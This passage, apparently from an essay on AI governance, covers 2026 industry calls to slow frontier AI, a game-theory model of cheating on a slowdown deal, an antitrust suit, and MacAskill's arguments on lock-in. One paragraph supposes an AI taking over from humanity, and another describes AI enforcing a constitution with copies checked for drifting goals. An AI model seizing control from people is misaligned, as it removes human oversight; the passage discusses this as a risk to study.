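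The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must decide the rules, not companies acting alone. At the end of July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

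*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on 12 September for slower AI progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. The four biggest AI laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

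Such an agreement is more likely to last if each side would notice cheating quickly. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two companies each get 3 if both go slowly and 2 if both speed up, while one that speeds up alone gets 4. Suppose they choose every month, each month has a 10% chance of being the last that matters, and a company that catches its rival cheating speeds up for good. A company that keeps the agreement gets a total of 30 on average. One that cheats gets 29.4 if its rival notices after six months, and 30.4 if its rival takes seven. If AI moves so fast that each month has a 30% chance of being the last that matters, cheating gets more than keeping the agreement even if the rival notices after two months.

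MacAskill thinks the United States and China are in a repeated game of this kind. He expects each to find out fairly soon if the other speeds up, because both are good at spying. He also thinks both countries' leaders would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, since it could threaten their positions. But he warns that better software alone might greatly increase what AI can do, and an inspector can't see that as easily as a new data centre.

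American competition law is a more immediate obstacle. On 18 September, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. But the signatories of the July statement think competition prevents companies from slowing down alone.

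Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Public support for an idea is weak evidence of a binding deal. Still, the suit may make companies wary of the detailed talks that such a deal would require.

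In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slower pace. A company in the lead gains if nobody can overtake it, even if its concern is sincere.

Governments have not agreed on an alternative. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI. President Donald Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Bloomberg reported in November that Trump accepted the need to manage AI's "bad elements" but still opposed robust regulation. Yet his administration had been willing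 to hold back particular models, making OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't limit the pace of development. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The proposal emphasised spreading the technology's benefits rather than slowing it down.

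In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. METR's measurements that month showed no slowdown, but companies had begun developing many of the tested models before September.

### Could this century's choices last?

A common objection is that even successful steering might not matter for long, because later events overwhelm the effects of most actions over centuries. People who accept this often make an exception for human extinction, because it is permanent. MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that several other events this century could also have lasting effects.

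He first questions whether extinction is a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. An AI that took over from humanity would probably build one too. So anyone who wants to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the distant future must already believe that some civilisations are predictably better than others. This is a good argument against treating extinction as the only exception, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict well which civilisations would be better.

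MacAskill then argues that past rulers failed to fix the course of the future because they died, their successors had other values, and inventions or foreign rivals upset their plans. He thinks technology could remove each of these limits. A government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AI in several places, and regularly restart the original to check that the versions in use still had the same goals. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design digital citizens who would never want to rebel. People might also alter their own minds so that no argument could change their beliefs. New inventions would stop causing upheaval once society had discovered nearly everything it could. Foreign rivals would matter less if one power dominated the world, or if weapons made territory much easier to defend than to attack.

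These mechanisms don't all have to exist at the start. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. It works only if each period makes the next one safer. With a constant 90% chance of surviving each period, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten in a row. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves each period, it has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

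MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that history's turmoil could end, but not that it will. Most of the mechanisms he describes also depend on people learning to build very advanced AI that reliably keeps the goals they give it.

MacAskill's case is weakest on whether anyone can tell which lasting changes would be good. Rulers who lived for centuries might entrench their mistakes or learn from them. He estimates, by judgement rather than calculation, that about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, measured as variance, will disappear this century. Still, a small chance of permanent effects would justify more care with irreversible decisions.

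### When nobody can find the right lever

Electricity, the printing press and agriculture all transformed the world, but the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in a 2018 talk on AI risk that it is hard to say what a person who had foreseen their importance could have done to change their long-run effects. If ways to change such effects are hard to find even in hindsight, people are unlikely to recognise them in advance.

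In the history of technology, a few people could sometimes have clearly changed the outcome, but mostly in small ways. A few engineers could have given the world a different railway gauge or different electrical plugs, and life would be much the same. Most AI researchers program in Python, which catches fewer errors before a program runs than stricter languages do. Even if that was a mistake, it is hard to name anyone who could have prevented it, or to show that it has made AI much more dangerous. The AI cases are a little more encouraging, since Schulman's vote and OpenClaw's default settings both made a difference, though neither determined whether chatbots or agents would spread.

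An intervention can also make things worse, as when people worried about AI founded companies that joined the race. Some of MacAskill's proposals carry a similar risk. One is for the United States to build a large lead over China, so that it would have room to slow down at the most dangerous moment. But building the lead means moving faster first, and China may respond by speeding up. MacAskill acknowledges the danger of an arms race and warns that a single dominant country could become autocratic. He expects many of the ideas on his list to prove misguided or even harmful.

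This unpredictability is a reason to avoid large commitments based on one forecast, but it is a weaker objection to measures that would be useful under many forecasts and are easy to abandon. For example, ways to check how much computing power a rival is using for training would help enforce a slowdown if governments wanted one, and developing them doesn't commit anyone to a pause. Even these tools could do harm, though, because a government could use them to control its own researchers.
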